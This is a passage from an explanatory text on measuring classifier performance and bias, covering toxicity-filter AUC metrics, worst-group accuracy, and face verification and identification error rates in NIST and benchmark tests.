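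IBM rebuilt its program and reported an error of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the auditors reported 17.0%. Most of the difference probably arises because IBM counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted whichever gender got the higher score. Leaving out uncertain answers usually lowers the error rate, and it can leave out more people from one group than another. In the 2017 test, the IBM program's confidence was near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A company that reports errors above a confidence threshold should therefore also report how much of each group fell below it. The auditors' figures have a similar but smaller omission, since they leave out faces that a program failed to detect.

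Amazon rejected the audit's result. Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, called the research misleading because it tested facial analysis, which describes a face, rather than facial recognition, which matches one face to another. VentureBeat reports that Amazon also said the auditors had not made their confidence threshold clear, and that its own tests of a newer version had found "no difference" in gender classification across ethnicities.

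Amazon was right that errors in guessing gender don't measure errors in matching faces, which need their own test. Its other points are weaker. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini answered that a program can be confident and wrong, that users often keep the default settings, and that some customers still run old versions. Amazon's internal result could be true of the new version without making the audit of the earlier one wrong.

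### Why a comment filter needs more than accuracy by group

Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not see how the errors would change at another threshold. Comment filters usually return a score. Perspective, a filter made by Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning so rude or disrespectful that it might drive someone out of a discussion. Each website can choose its own threshold for hiding a comment or sending it to a moderator.

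An early version of the toxic-comment filter gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the filter had done well on its test data before users noticed the problem. The team then found that most training comments with words for race, religion or gender had toxic labels. The filter had apparently learned to treat these words as a sign of abuse.

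Accuracy for each identity would be a poor way to measure this because toxicity is more common in comments about some identities than others. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, assembled 1.8 million online comments, of which human raters labeled 8% toxic. The share was 15% among comments that mentioned men and 28% among those that mentioned homosexuality. A filter that never flagged anything would be 85% accurate on comments about men but only 72% accurate on comments about homosexuality, even though it treats every comment alike.

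ROC-AUC avoids this problem, whereas PR-AUC can favor groups with more toxic comments. However, calculating ROC-AUC separately for each identity can still miss the fault in Perspective, because this compares comments only with others that mention the same identity, while a website applies one threshold to all its comments.

Borkan and colleagues therefore compute three ROC-AUCs for each identity, using toxic and harmless comments from different places:

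- **Subgroup AUC:** the toxic and harmless comments both mention the identity. A low value means the filter can't tell them apart within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative"): the toxic comments do not mention the identity and the harmless ones do. A low value means that harmless comments about the identity are likely to become false alarms.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive"): the toxic comments mention the identity and the harmless ones do not. A low value means that the filter is likely to miss abuse aimed at the group.

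### Eight comments

A small example shows how a filter can rank perfectly within each group and still treat one of them badly.

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Comments that name an identity | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.83 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores above every harmless one, so ROC-AUC is 1.0 for both ordinary and identity comments. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0, because the toxic identity comments (0.95 and 0.92) both score above the harmless ordinary ones (0.20 and 0.10). For the BPSN AUC, the ordinary toxic comment at 0.90 scores above both harmless identity comments, but the one at 0.80 scores below both. Two of the four pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

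With a threshold of 0.5, a website would hide both harmless comments that name an identity but show both harmless ordinary comments. Raising the threshold to 0.87 would show all four, but also the toxic comment that scored 0.80. No single threshold classifies all eight comments correctly. The site could set a higher threshold for comments that name an identity, but it would then need to detect those comments reliably and justify treating them differently.

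If we pool the eight comments, 14 of the 16 toxic–harmless pairs are in the right order, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.875. This is the average of the four areas, (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4, because each accounts for four of the 16 pairs. ROC-AUC does not depend on the mix of classes, but it does depend on the mix of groups, because the pooled area weights each of the four areas by its share of the pairs. If there were 100 copies of every ordinary comment, only 200 of 40,804 pairs would be in the wrong order, and the pooled area would rise to 0.995 while the BPSN AUC stayed at 0.5.

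The same thing happens with real comments. In Borkan and colleagues' data, harmless comments labeled as mentioning homosexuality make up less than 0.5% of all harmless comments. If an otherwise perfect filter scored them all above every toxic comment on other subjects, its pooled ROC-AUC would fall by only about 0.005. The true share may be somewhat larger, since raters checked only about 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments for mentions of identities.

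### What the areas found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity filter with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had added harmless training comments that used identity words. They began with 77,000 short artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity words. The table shows three of the words with the lowest results:

| Word | Subgroup AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version |
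|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version of the filter scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without the word 57% of the time. This problem was barely visible in the subgroup AUC, which was 0.98, and the BNSP AUC was 1.0. The added data helped a lot, but the problem remained for "gay".

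On real comments, the areas under the curve were lower and varied more between identities than on the artificial sentences. The sixth version improved on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new data, but hardly changed on comments of all lengths. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among the short ones, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The artificial sentences were useful for finding a severe fault tied to one word, but they made the repair look more effective than it was on real comments.

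The three areas also miss score differences that are too small to rank a harmless comment above a toxic one. Suppose harmless comments about a religion score 0.4, other harmless comments score 0.1, and all toxic comments score above 0.8. All three areas are then 1.0, but a site with a threshold of 0.3 would hide the harmless comments about the religion and show the other harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, calculated separately for harmless and toxic comments. It is the probability that a comment about the identity outscores a comment of the same class about something else, minus one half. A gap of zero means neither group tends to score higher. The religion here would have a gap of 0.5 for harmless comments.

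For "homosexual", the gap for harmless sentences fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the two versions of Perspective, even though the BPSN AUC more than doubled. The sixth version still scored those sentences unusually high, but now mostly below the toxic ones. Whether these high scores matter depends on where websites set their thresholds. The gap can also be near zero even when a group's scores are much more spread out than everyone else's, if the averages are the same.

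### The score in Jigsaw's competition

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to find filters with less of this bias. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw's slides for Data Council. A ranking needs one number, so the organizers combined the overall ROC-AUC with the three areas for each of nine identities:

score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × (M(subgroup) + M(BPSN) + M(BNSP))

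*M* is a power mean. To compute it, we raise each identity's area to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*th root of the average. *HateXplain* (2020), which later used the same three areas to test hate-speech classifiers on ten communities, writes it as

*M* = ((1/*N*) × sum of *m*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *N* is the number of identities and *m* is the area for each one. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. The competition used *p* = −5, which gives low values much more influence. Suppose a filter has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.50 for the ninth. The ordinary average is 0.90, but the power mean is 0.73. A team therefore gained more from fixing its worst identity than from small improvements on the others.

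The final score can still hide a serious failure. If we treat the eight comments above as a competition with a single identity, the score is 0.25 × (0.875 + 1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.84, which looks respectable even though the filter can't separate harmless identity comments from ordinary abuse. The score is useful for ranking entries, but a website choosing a filter should look at the separate AUCs.

The contest is still in use as one of 75 past Kaggle competitions in OpenAI's MLE-bench, which measures how well AI agents do machine-learning work. The benchmark's grading code rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the areas under the ROC curves. Each curve then has only one threshold, so the area under it equals balanced accuracy. Rounding would lower the area in the eight-comment example from 0.84 to 0.69, because all six comments scored above 0.5 would become ties. An agent therefore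 gets no credit for correctly ordering comments that fall on the same side of 0.5.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers a toxicity detector, trained partly on the competition's data, for checking the output of language models. Any bias left in that detector could make one language model look more toxic than another simply because it mentions certain groups more often.

### How many people a group needs

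Group rates come from fewer cases than the overall figure, so they are less certain. In the South African part of Gender Shades, none of the three programs misclassified any of the roughly 27 lighter-skinned women, and Buolamwini and Gebru call Face++ flawless on this group. But the exact 95% confidence interval for zero errors in 27 cases runs from 0% to 12.8%. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned women in the full test set was 7.1%, and a program with that rate would make no mistakes on 27 women about 14% of the time.

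The main finding is much more certain, because sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between the groups. IBM's program misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women, which gives an interval of about 29% to 41% for the error rate. It misclassified one of 385 lighter-skinned men, which gives an upper limit of about 1.4%.

Small groups make ROC-AUC uncertain as well. Borkan and colleagues show results for every identity with more than 100 short comments. For a group of 100 comments, 28 toxic and 72 harmless, with a measured ROC-AUC of 0.85, a standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.95. Differences of a few hundredths between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

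An auditor can estimate in advance how many people a group needs. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points requires about 860 people. Few audits have that many in every group, and each further division makes the groups smaller. The parliamentary portraits included about eight darker-skinned women from European countries, far too few to show whether the programs did better on them than on African women.

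The choice of groups can also hide failures. The competition's nine identities did not include transgender people, probably because too few comments mentioned them. Borkan and colleagues' data have about 2,500 such comments, of which 21% are toxic, and a team could have made its filter worse on these comments while hardly changing its score. The score also did not cover combinations such as Black women, although Gender Shades had shown that error rates can be highest for such a combination.

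### The worst group

An obvious response is to report accuracy for the worst-performing group. Researchers who try to make image classifiers more robust often do this, and one of their standard tests is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so the classifier can do well by using the background instead of the bird.

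Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. If new images had the same mix, getting every one of these wrong would cost about 1.2 points of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the largest loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the right answers:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
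|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, with a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose ordinary training, gaining 0.7 points on average but losing almost 25 points on the worst group. The stronger penalty matters because large networks can memorize their training images. Without it, both methods classified every group perfectly in training, but the worst-group method reached only 76.9% on new images.

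The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Most audits can't make more examples of a rare group this way.

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward when groups are small, because a group often has the lowest result just by chance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of ten groups, and an auditor tests 50 people from each. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 83%, even though the groups don't differ. With 500 people per group, it would average about 88%. An auditor who reports the worst group should therefore give its size and a confidence interval, and ideally confirm the result on new people from that group.

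Researchers still use Waterbirds, now also in a version with corrected labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when the mix of species within the minority group changes between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy dropped considerably for most of the older methods. One of them, PDE, slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after such a shift. A group's accuracy is an average over the kinds of cases within it, so it can change with their proportions, just as overall accuracy does.

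## Face verification: are these two photos the same person?

Amazon responded to the audit of its gender classifier by saying that describing a face is a different task from matching one. The simplest matching task is verification, or 1:1 matching, in which software compares two photos to determine whether they show the same person. Phones do this to unlock for their owners, and border gates do it to check travelers against their passport photos.

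### From two photos to a decision

The software first finds the face in each photo and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photos of the same person. The software compares the two vectors to get a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by Grother, the scientist who runs the face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

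In face verification, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the software wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. If "same person" is the positive class, FMR is the false positive rate and FNMR is one minus recall. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR, and the equal error rate is their value at the threshold where they are equal. Grother has long held that a single percentage can't describe the accuracy of a face-recognition algorithm. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), he described a plot of FNMR against FMR as the standard report.

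A similarity score means little until someone works out which FMR it corresponds to. Grother gives the scores of four algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The last column is the share of different-person pairs that score at least as high:

| Algorithm | Score | FMR at that score |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent (Thales), 2014 | 2521 | 48% |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% |
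| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | below 1 in 2 million |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million |

NEC's score is higher than Paravision's but is much weaker evidence that the photos show the same person, because NEC's 2014 algorithm gives scores that high to one in 500 pairs of different people. It would have matched the two photographs of Lennon at a threshold set for an FMR of 1%, but rejected them at a threshold set for one in a million.

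### Labeled Faces in the Wild

For years the best-known test of face verification, *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), used accuracy as its only measure. The dataset contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, collected to study faces in everyday poses and lighting. The test uses 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, divided into ten subsets. A researcher trains on nine subsets, tests on the tenth, repeats this until each subset has served as the test, and reports the mean accuracy with its standard error. The researcher must choose the threshold without looking at the test pairs, and so cannot pick the one that gives the best result on them.

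By the mid-2010s the leading systems scored above 99% on the benchmark. A 2016 survey by its creators, Learned-Miller, Huang, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, found that performance on parts of it was approaching 100%. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2016), in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, notes that several groups had passed human performance and come close to perfect results. Biometric Update reports that Camvi Technologies announced a record of 99.87%.

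That score is about as high as a perfect verifier could get. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page lists seven test pairs labeled "same person" that show two different people. The dataset's creators left them in to keep new results comparable with old ones. A verifier that judged every pair correctly would therefore score 5,993 out of 6,000, or 99.88%, and Camvi's figure corresponds to about eight errors. A verifier could score higher only by judging at least one of the mislabeled pairs wrongly.

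### Accuracy without balanced pairs

Class imbalance does not distort these accuracies, because the test has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs by design. Plain accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, 1 − (FMR + FNMR) / 2.

Same-person and different-person pairs don't occur in equal numbers unless someone selects them that way. Two photos each of 1,000 people make 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, of which 1,000 show the same person and 1,998,000 show different people. A program that always answers "different" is 99.95% accurate on these pairs.

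A verifier with an FNMR of 1% and an FMR of 0.1% would be 99.45% accurate on balanced pairs. On the full set of pairs, it would wrongly reject 10 of the 1,000 same-person pairs and wrongly match 1,998 different-person pairs, so two thirds of its matches would be wrong. Its accuracy would still be 99.90%, which is lower than that of the program that never finds a match.

At a border gate the imbalance is reversed, since nearly every traveler is the person in the passport. If one in 10,000 is an impostor, a gate that opens for everybody is 99.99% accurate. A verifier that stopped the impostor but also turned away 14 genuine travelers would be less accurate, at 99.86%. FMR and FNMR don't depend on the share of impostors, so they can describe both the photo collection and the gate.

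### A high false match rate

Balancing the pairs solves the imbalance problem, but it makes the test a poor guide to security. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, accuracy gives equal weight to the false match rate and the false non-match rate, so the most accurate threshold is usually near the one where the two rates are equal. A verifier that is 99.5% accurate there has a false match rate of about 0.5%. If a phone used that threshold, about one stranger in 200 could unlock it. Apple puts the chance for Face ID at about one in a million, 5,000 times lower.

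In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST criticizes the benchmark for using what is essentially an equal error rate and for setting an easy task, "one-to-one verification at very high false match rates". NIST contrasts this task with uses such as background checks and detecting duplicate identity records, which need much stricter thresholds.

Raising the threshold and testing on the same 6,000 pairs would not answer this criticism, because the sample is too small to set a threshold for a very low FMR. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, FNMR is the share of same-person pairs that fall below a threshold set to achieve a specified FMR. To set one for an FMR of one in a million, a tester can score 100 million different-person pairs and place the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores reach it. With only 3,000 different-person pairs, the lowest nonzero FMR a tester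 can observe is one in 3,000.

If the true FMR were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 independent different-person pairs would still have a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of producing no false matches. A perfect result on these pairs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FMR is below about 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the FMR at which NIST tests software for borders.

### How many pairs a small rate needs

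The same calculation works for other rates. If no false match occurs, the tester needs about 3 / FMR pairs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the target FMR. Measuring the rate takes more pairs, because the tester has to see some false matches. With 100 false matches, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%.

| FMR | Pairs needed if none match falsely | Pairs expected to give 100 false matches | People needed, with one photo each |
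|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 450 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 4,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 14,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 45,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion | 141,000 |

The last column gives the number of people needed to form the pairs in the column before it. It grows slowly because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 different-person pairs. These pairs are not independent, because one person with an unremarkable face may falsely match many others. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

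The photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild could have supported tests at a much lower FMR. One photo of each of its 5,749 people gives 16.5 million different-person pairs, which would produce about 16 false matches at an FMR of one in a million. But label errors would be a serious problem at that rate. The home page lists three people who each appear under two names. A good verifier would match all three, and the test would count these correct answers as false matches.

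Same-person pairs are harder to collect because each person has to be photographed at least twice. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results*, a fingerprint test, based each false non-match rate (FNMR) on 125,000 same-person comparisons, so a measured rate below 0.954% was enough for 95% certainty that the true rate was below 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the measured rate would have to be below about 0.7%.

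The choice of different-person pairs matters as well as their number. Labeled Faces in the Wild pairs strangers at random, often a man with a woman or a young person with an old one. Fine-grained LFW, a harder variant, describes almost all of these pairs as easy to tell apart and replaces them with 3,000 pairs of people whom human raters picked for looking alike. NIST's current tests compare strangers only with others of the same sex. If a group is half men and half women and the software almost never matches a man with a woman, including mixed-sex pairs would roughly halve the measured FMR without making the software any better.

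### Why ROC-AUC is no better here

ROC-AUC averages recall over all FMRs from 0 to 1, but a border agency cares only about the lowest FMRs. The part of the curve with an FMR below one in a million is only 0.000001 wide, so it adds at most 0.000001 to the area. Two verifiers could have completely different recall there and almost the same ROC-AUC.

To see how bad this can be, suppose that the scores of same-person pairs and of different-person pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves then determines every measure:

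| FNMR at an FMR of one in a million | ROC-AUC | Best accuracy on balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999997 | 99.98% |
| 20% | 0.99996 | 99.74% |
| 50% | 0.9996 | 99.13% |

All three areas round to 1.000. The last verifier would reject half of genuine users at the stricter threshold, yet it would score above 99% on a benchmark like Labeled Faces in the Wild. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, so exact figures will differ, but the area will be close to 1 for any verifier worth buying.

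Reporting FNMR at a stated FMR avoids this. The tester sets each algorithm's threshold to give the required FMR, then compares the FNMRs. All the algorithms then accept strangers at the same rate, so they differ only in how many genuine users they reject. If a buyer has not yet chosen an FMR, a plot of FNMR against FMR shows the FNMR at each possible choice. Grother points out that the FMR axis usually has to be logarithmic, because a linear axis would squeeze every rate that matters in practice against the edge.

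### NIST's results in 2026

NIST has run its 1:1 evaluation continuously since 2017. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that they never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by one of the developers, summarizes the results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST's table listed 451 developers with one algorithm each:

| Photos compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
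|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

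The best algorithm and the FMR both vary across rows, so a claim that a product "fails 0.2% of the time" would be hard to interpret on its own.

An officer takes the border photos with a webcam, while the kiosk works unattended. Many kiosk photos show the face from above, and some cut part of it off. Even at a more lenient FMR, the best algorithm rejects 334 of every 10,000 genuine pairs that include a kiosk photo, compared with 14 of every 10,000 genuine pairs of a visa photo and a border photo. An agency planning an unattended gate should therefore look at the kiosk results first.

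The choice of algorithm also matters more when the photos are worse. The median FNMR is about twice the best on ordinary mugshots but about 17 times the best on border photos. Buyers still have many good algorithms to choose from. In one update of the evaluation, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photos had an FNMR of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

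There is no overall winner. NIST's online table is sorted by the visa-and-border result by default, and many people take that order as the ranking. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that only two developers were in the top ten on every set of photos, and that one of them was fifth in the table despite having the second-lowest average error. Klare, who works for the American developer ROC, adds that no continuing benchmark tests matching a selfie to an identity card, although banks use this check widely.

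### When the stated rate does not hold

An FMR of one in a million applies to a particular threshold and kind of photo. If an agency keeps the threshold and the photos get worse, the FMR can rise. Grother shows that this happens when people turn their heads and when images have very low resolution. Two different faces shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score. The agency would then have more false matches as well as more false non-matches. FMR also differs between demographic groups at the same threshold, and Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that these disparities persist in the latest results.

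The rate also describes strangers who make no effort to deceive. Someone who borrows a passport will probably pick one whose owner looks similar, and identical twins are hard for any algorithm to tell apart. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to be wrong for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. An attacker may also hold up a photo or bypass the camera and feed a stolen image directly into the software. Klare considers the second method the biggest threat to verification by phone. A low FMR doesn't protect against this, since the stolen image shows the right person, so developers need to test for such attacks separately.

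### The case for still lower rates

The best results on easy photos have almost stopped improving. According to Neurotechnology's page, the best FNMR on mugshots is now 0.20%, compared with 0.21% in March 2023. Singal (2026) also describes the leading algorithms as converging on the mature benchmarks in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*. Klare found clear progress on harder photos. When heads were turned by more than 45 degrees, the ten best algorithms of the previous three years made less than a third as many errors as the ten best older ones.

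Klare suspects that the mugshot test has become too lenient to show further gains. In NIST's tests of searches through large mugshot galleries, the leading algorithms' error rates still differed and were still falling. A search compares one photo with everybody in the gallery, so it needs a much lower FMR than a single comparison does. With 12 million people enrolled, an FMR of one in a million would produce about 12 false matches per search. Klare therefore proposes that the 1:1 tests report FNMR at FMRs of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, but acknowledges the "large data burden" this would create.

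NIST's mugshot set is large enough for this, with more than a million people who make about 500 billion different-person pairs. The labels are a harder problem. Grother names lookalike relatives and individuals recorded under two identities as causes of very high scores between supposedly different people in the mugshots. If one person in 1,000 had a second identity, a set of 141,000 people would contain 141 mislabeled pairs, while an FMR of one in 100 million would allow only 100 false matches. The tester would have to raise the threshold until even true matches failed. A million people would produce 1,000 mislabeled pairs against an allowance of about 5,000, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Testing a very low FMR therefore requires a larger collection than the earlier table suggests, with cleaner labels.

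Klare also suggests that the lack of progress on mugshots may be due to unusable photos or wrong labels. If all the top algorithms fail on the same pairs, those pairs may be mislabeled. Stricter thresholds would not fix those cases, and Klare suggests that NIST examine them and publish its findings. This seems the better first step, since it would show how much of the 0.20% any algorithm could still remove.

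For a phone or a border gate, a lower FMR would probably add little security, because the impostors who matter are not random strangers. A lower FMR would be more useful for choosing software that searches galleries. NIST already uses verification results to screen developers for its search tests, and in October 2026 it set a new minimum accuracy for entrants, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

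## Face identification: when rank-1 accuracy is the right report

Verification compares a photo with one claimed identity. Identification, or 1:N search, compares the photo with everyone in a database to find out who the person is. Police use it to identify the person in a crime-scene photo, and passport offices use it to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The database is called the gallery, and the photo being identified is called the probe. Most software computes a similarity score between the probe and each person in the gallery, then returns a list of candidates, the most similar first.

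### Closed-set and open-set searches

In a closed-set search, the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery, while in an open-set search they may be absent. NIST says closed-set uses are rare and gives two examples. A cruise ship has enrolled all its passengers, so anyone who boards should be in its gallery. After a plane crash, investigators who identify victims by their teeth know whose dental records to compare. Police searches are usually open-set because some people are being arrested for the first time.

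A search is mated if the person is in the gallery and non-mated if not. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of mated searches in which the right person comes first in the candidate list. The hit rate at rank *R* is the share in which the right person is among the first *R* candidates, and the cumulative match characteristic plots that rate against *R*. Suppose the right person comes first in seven of ten mated searches, third in two and 80th in one. Rank-1 accuracy is 70%, and the curve rises to 90% at rank 3 and stays there until rank 80.

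These curves can cross, as ROC curves can. In 2018 NIST tested algorithms on a gallery of 12 million people with one mugshot each. NEC-2 failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of mated searches and failed to rank them in the top 50 in 0.25%. For Microsoft-5, the miss rates were 0.52% and 0.21%. A detective who looks only at the first candidate would do better with NEC-2, while one who looks at 50 would do slightly better with Microsoft-5.

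### Many classes and no majority

Rank-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy on a task with one class per enrolled person. Always giving the same answer scores poorly on this task, unlike always forecasting "no tornado", because no single answer is right very often. NIST ran 154,549 mated mugshot searches, each for a different person, so a program that always gave the same name would be right at most once. Since each person counted once, rank-1 accuracy in this test was also balanced accuracy. The two would differ if some people had more probes than others.

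Rank-1 accuracy is still an average over whoever the tester searches for, so it can hide poor performance on some groups of people or kinds of photo, such as old ones. NIST enrolled the earliest mugshots of 3.1 million adults and searched for the same people with later ones. The Microsoft-4 algorithm's rank-1 miss rate was 0.3% when the photos were at most two years apart and 1.6% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. A test made up mostly of recent photos would give a miss rate near 0.3%, which would be too low an estimate for an agency with old records.

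### Gallery size and MegaFace

Rank-1 accuracy also depends on how many people are enrolled. Suppose each stranger in the gallery has a probability *q* of scoring above the right person, independently of the others. With *N* people enrolled, the right person comes first with probability

(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1)

If *q* is one in 100,000, rank-1 accuracy is 99% in a gallery of 1,000 people, 37% in a gallery of 100,000 and 0.005% in a gallery of a million. A report of rank-1 accuracy therefore needs to include the gallery size. With two people enrolled, the right person has to outscore just one stranger, so rank-1 accuracy is close in meaning to ROC-AUC.

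Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues built the MegaFace benchmark to test this effect. They hid a photo of the right person among "distractors", which are photos of other people, and increased the number of distractors from ten to a million. Algorithms that scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild had rank-1 accuracies of only about 35% to 75% with a million distractors. Later algorithms, such as ArcFace, did much better, but wrong labels in the benchmark lowered their scores. When ArcFace's developers corrected the labels by hand, its rank-1 accuracy rose from 81% to 98%, so about nine tenths of its apparent errors came from wrong labels.

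Another weakness of MegaFace was that every search was mated, meaning the right person was always in the gallery. NIST calls this bad practice, partly because developers can exploit it if they know about it. Such a test also can't show what the software does when the person isn't in the gallery. An algorithm that gives strangers very high scores isn't penalized on MegaFace as long as the right person scores higher.

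### Three uses of a search

NIST measures two error rates to cover people who aren't in the database as well. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for these people (non-mated searches) that return anyone with a score at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database (mated searches) that fail to return the right person, because that person ranks too low or scores below the threshold. The rank-1 miss rate is the FNIR when the threshold is zero and only the first candidate counts.

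NIST distinguishes three uses of face search, which call for different settings and measures:

| Use | Example | Threshold | Human role | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Letting members into a gym | High, for security | Helps people the software wrongly rejects and looks for impostors | FNIR at a low FPIR |
| Negative identification (watchlist) | Finding a deported person, or a second license application by the same driver | High, to limit false alarms | Checks each alarm | FNIR at a low FPIR |
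| Investigation | Naming a suspect or a detainee without documents | Zero | Checks a list of candidates after every search | Miss rates at ranks 1 to 50 |

Most searches at the gym are mated and should return one name, while most watchlist searches are non-mated and should return an empty list. The threshold for a watchlist depends on how many alarms the staff can check. In NIST's example, a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review 10 cases an hour. If they work around the clock, they can review 240 cases a day, so the office might set the threshold for an FPIR of 240 / 10,000, or 2.4%.

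Rank-1 accuracy is a suitable measure for investigations, which can do without a threshold because they involve few searches and people have plenty of time to review each one. If detectives routinely look further down the list, they also need the hit rate at the rank where they stop.

### A list that is never empty

Without a threshold, the software returns the same number of candidates whoever is in the photo. Suppose a police force always asks for 50. A search for someone who has never been arrested then returns 50 people, all of them wrong. Every non-mated search returns somebody, so the FPIR is 100% for every algorithm.

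The chance that the first candidate is the right person therefore depends heavily on how often the person is enrolled. If *β* is the share of searches that are mated, the first candidate is correct in a share *β* × rank-1 accuracy of all searches. This product is the precision at rank 1, and *β* is the prevalence.

The reviewers' workload also depends on *β*. A reviewer looks at the first candidate, then at the second if the first is wrong, and so on up to a limit of *R*. NIST derives the average number of candidates reviewed per search as

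*R* − *β* × (sum of the hit rates at ranks 1 to *R* − 1)

The table shows the results of both formulas for NEC-2 with 12 million people enrolled and a limit of 50 candidates, assuming that reviewers always recognize the right person and never accept a wrong one.

| Share of searches that are mated | First candidate is correct | Candidates reviewed per search |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 1.1 |
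| 90% | 89.7% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 49.8% | 25.6 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 45.1 |

NEC-2's rank-1 accuracy is 99.7% in every row. But if half the searches are for people who are not enrolled, the top candidate is wrong in half of all searches, and reviewers spend nearly all their time on searches that cannot succeed. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they may trust the top candidate too much because the system is 99.7% accurate. A police force that quotes rank-1 accuracy should therefore also estimate how many of its searches are for people who are enrolled.

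### First on the list but below the threshold

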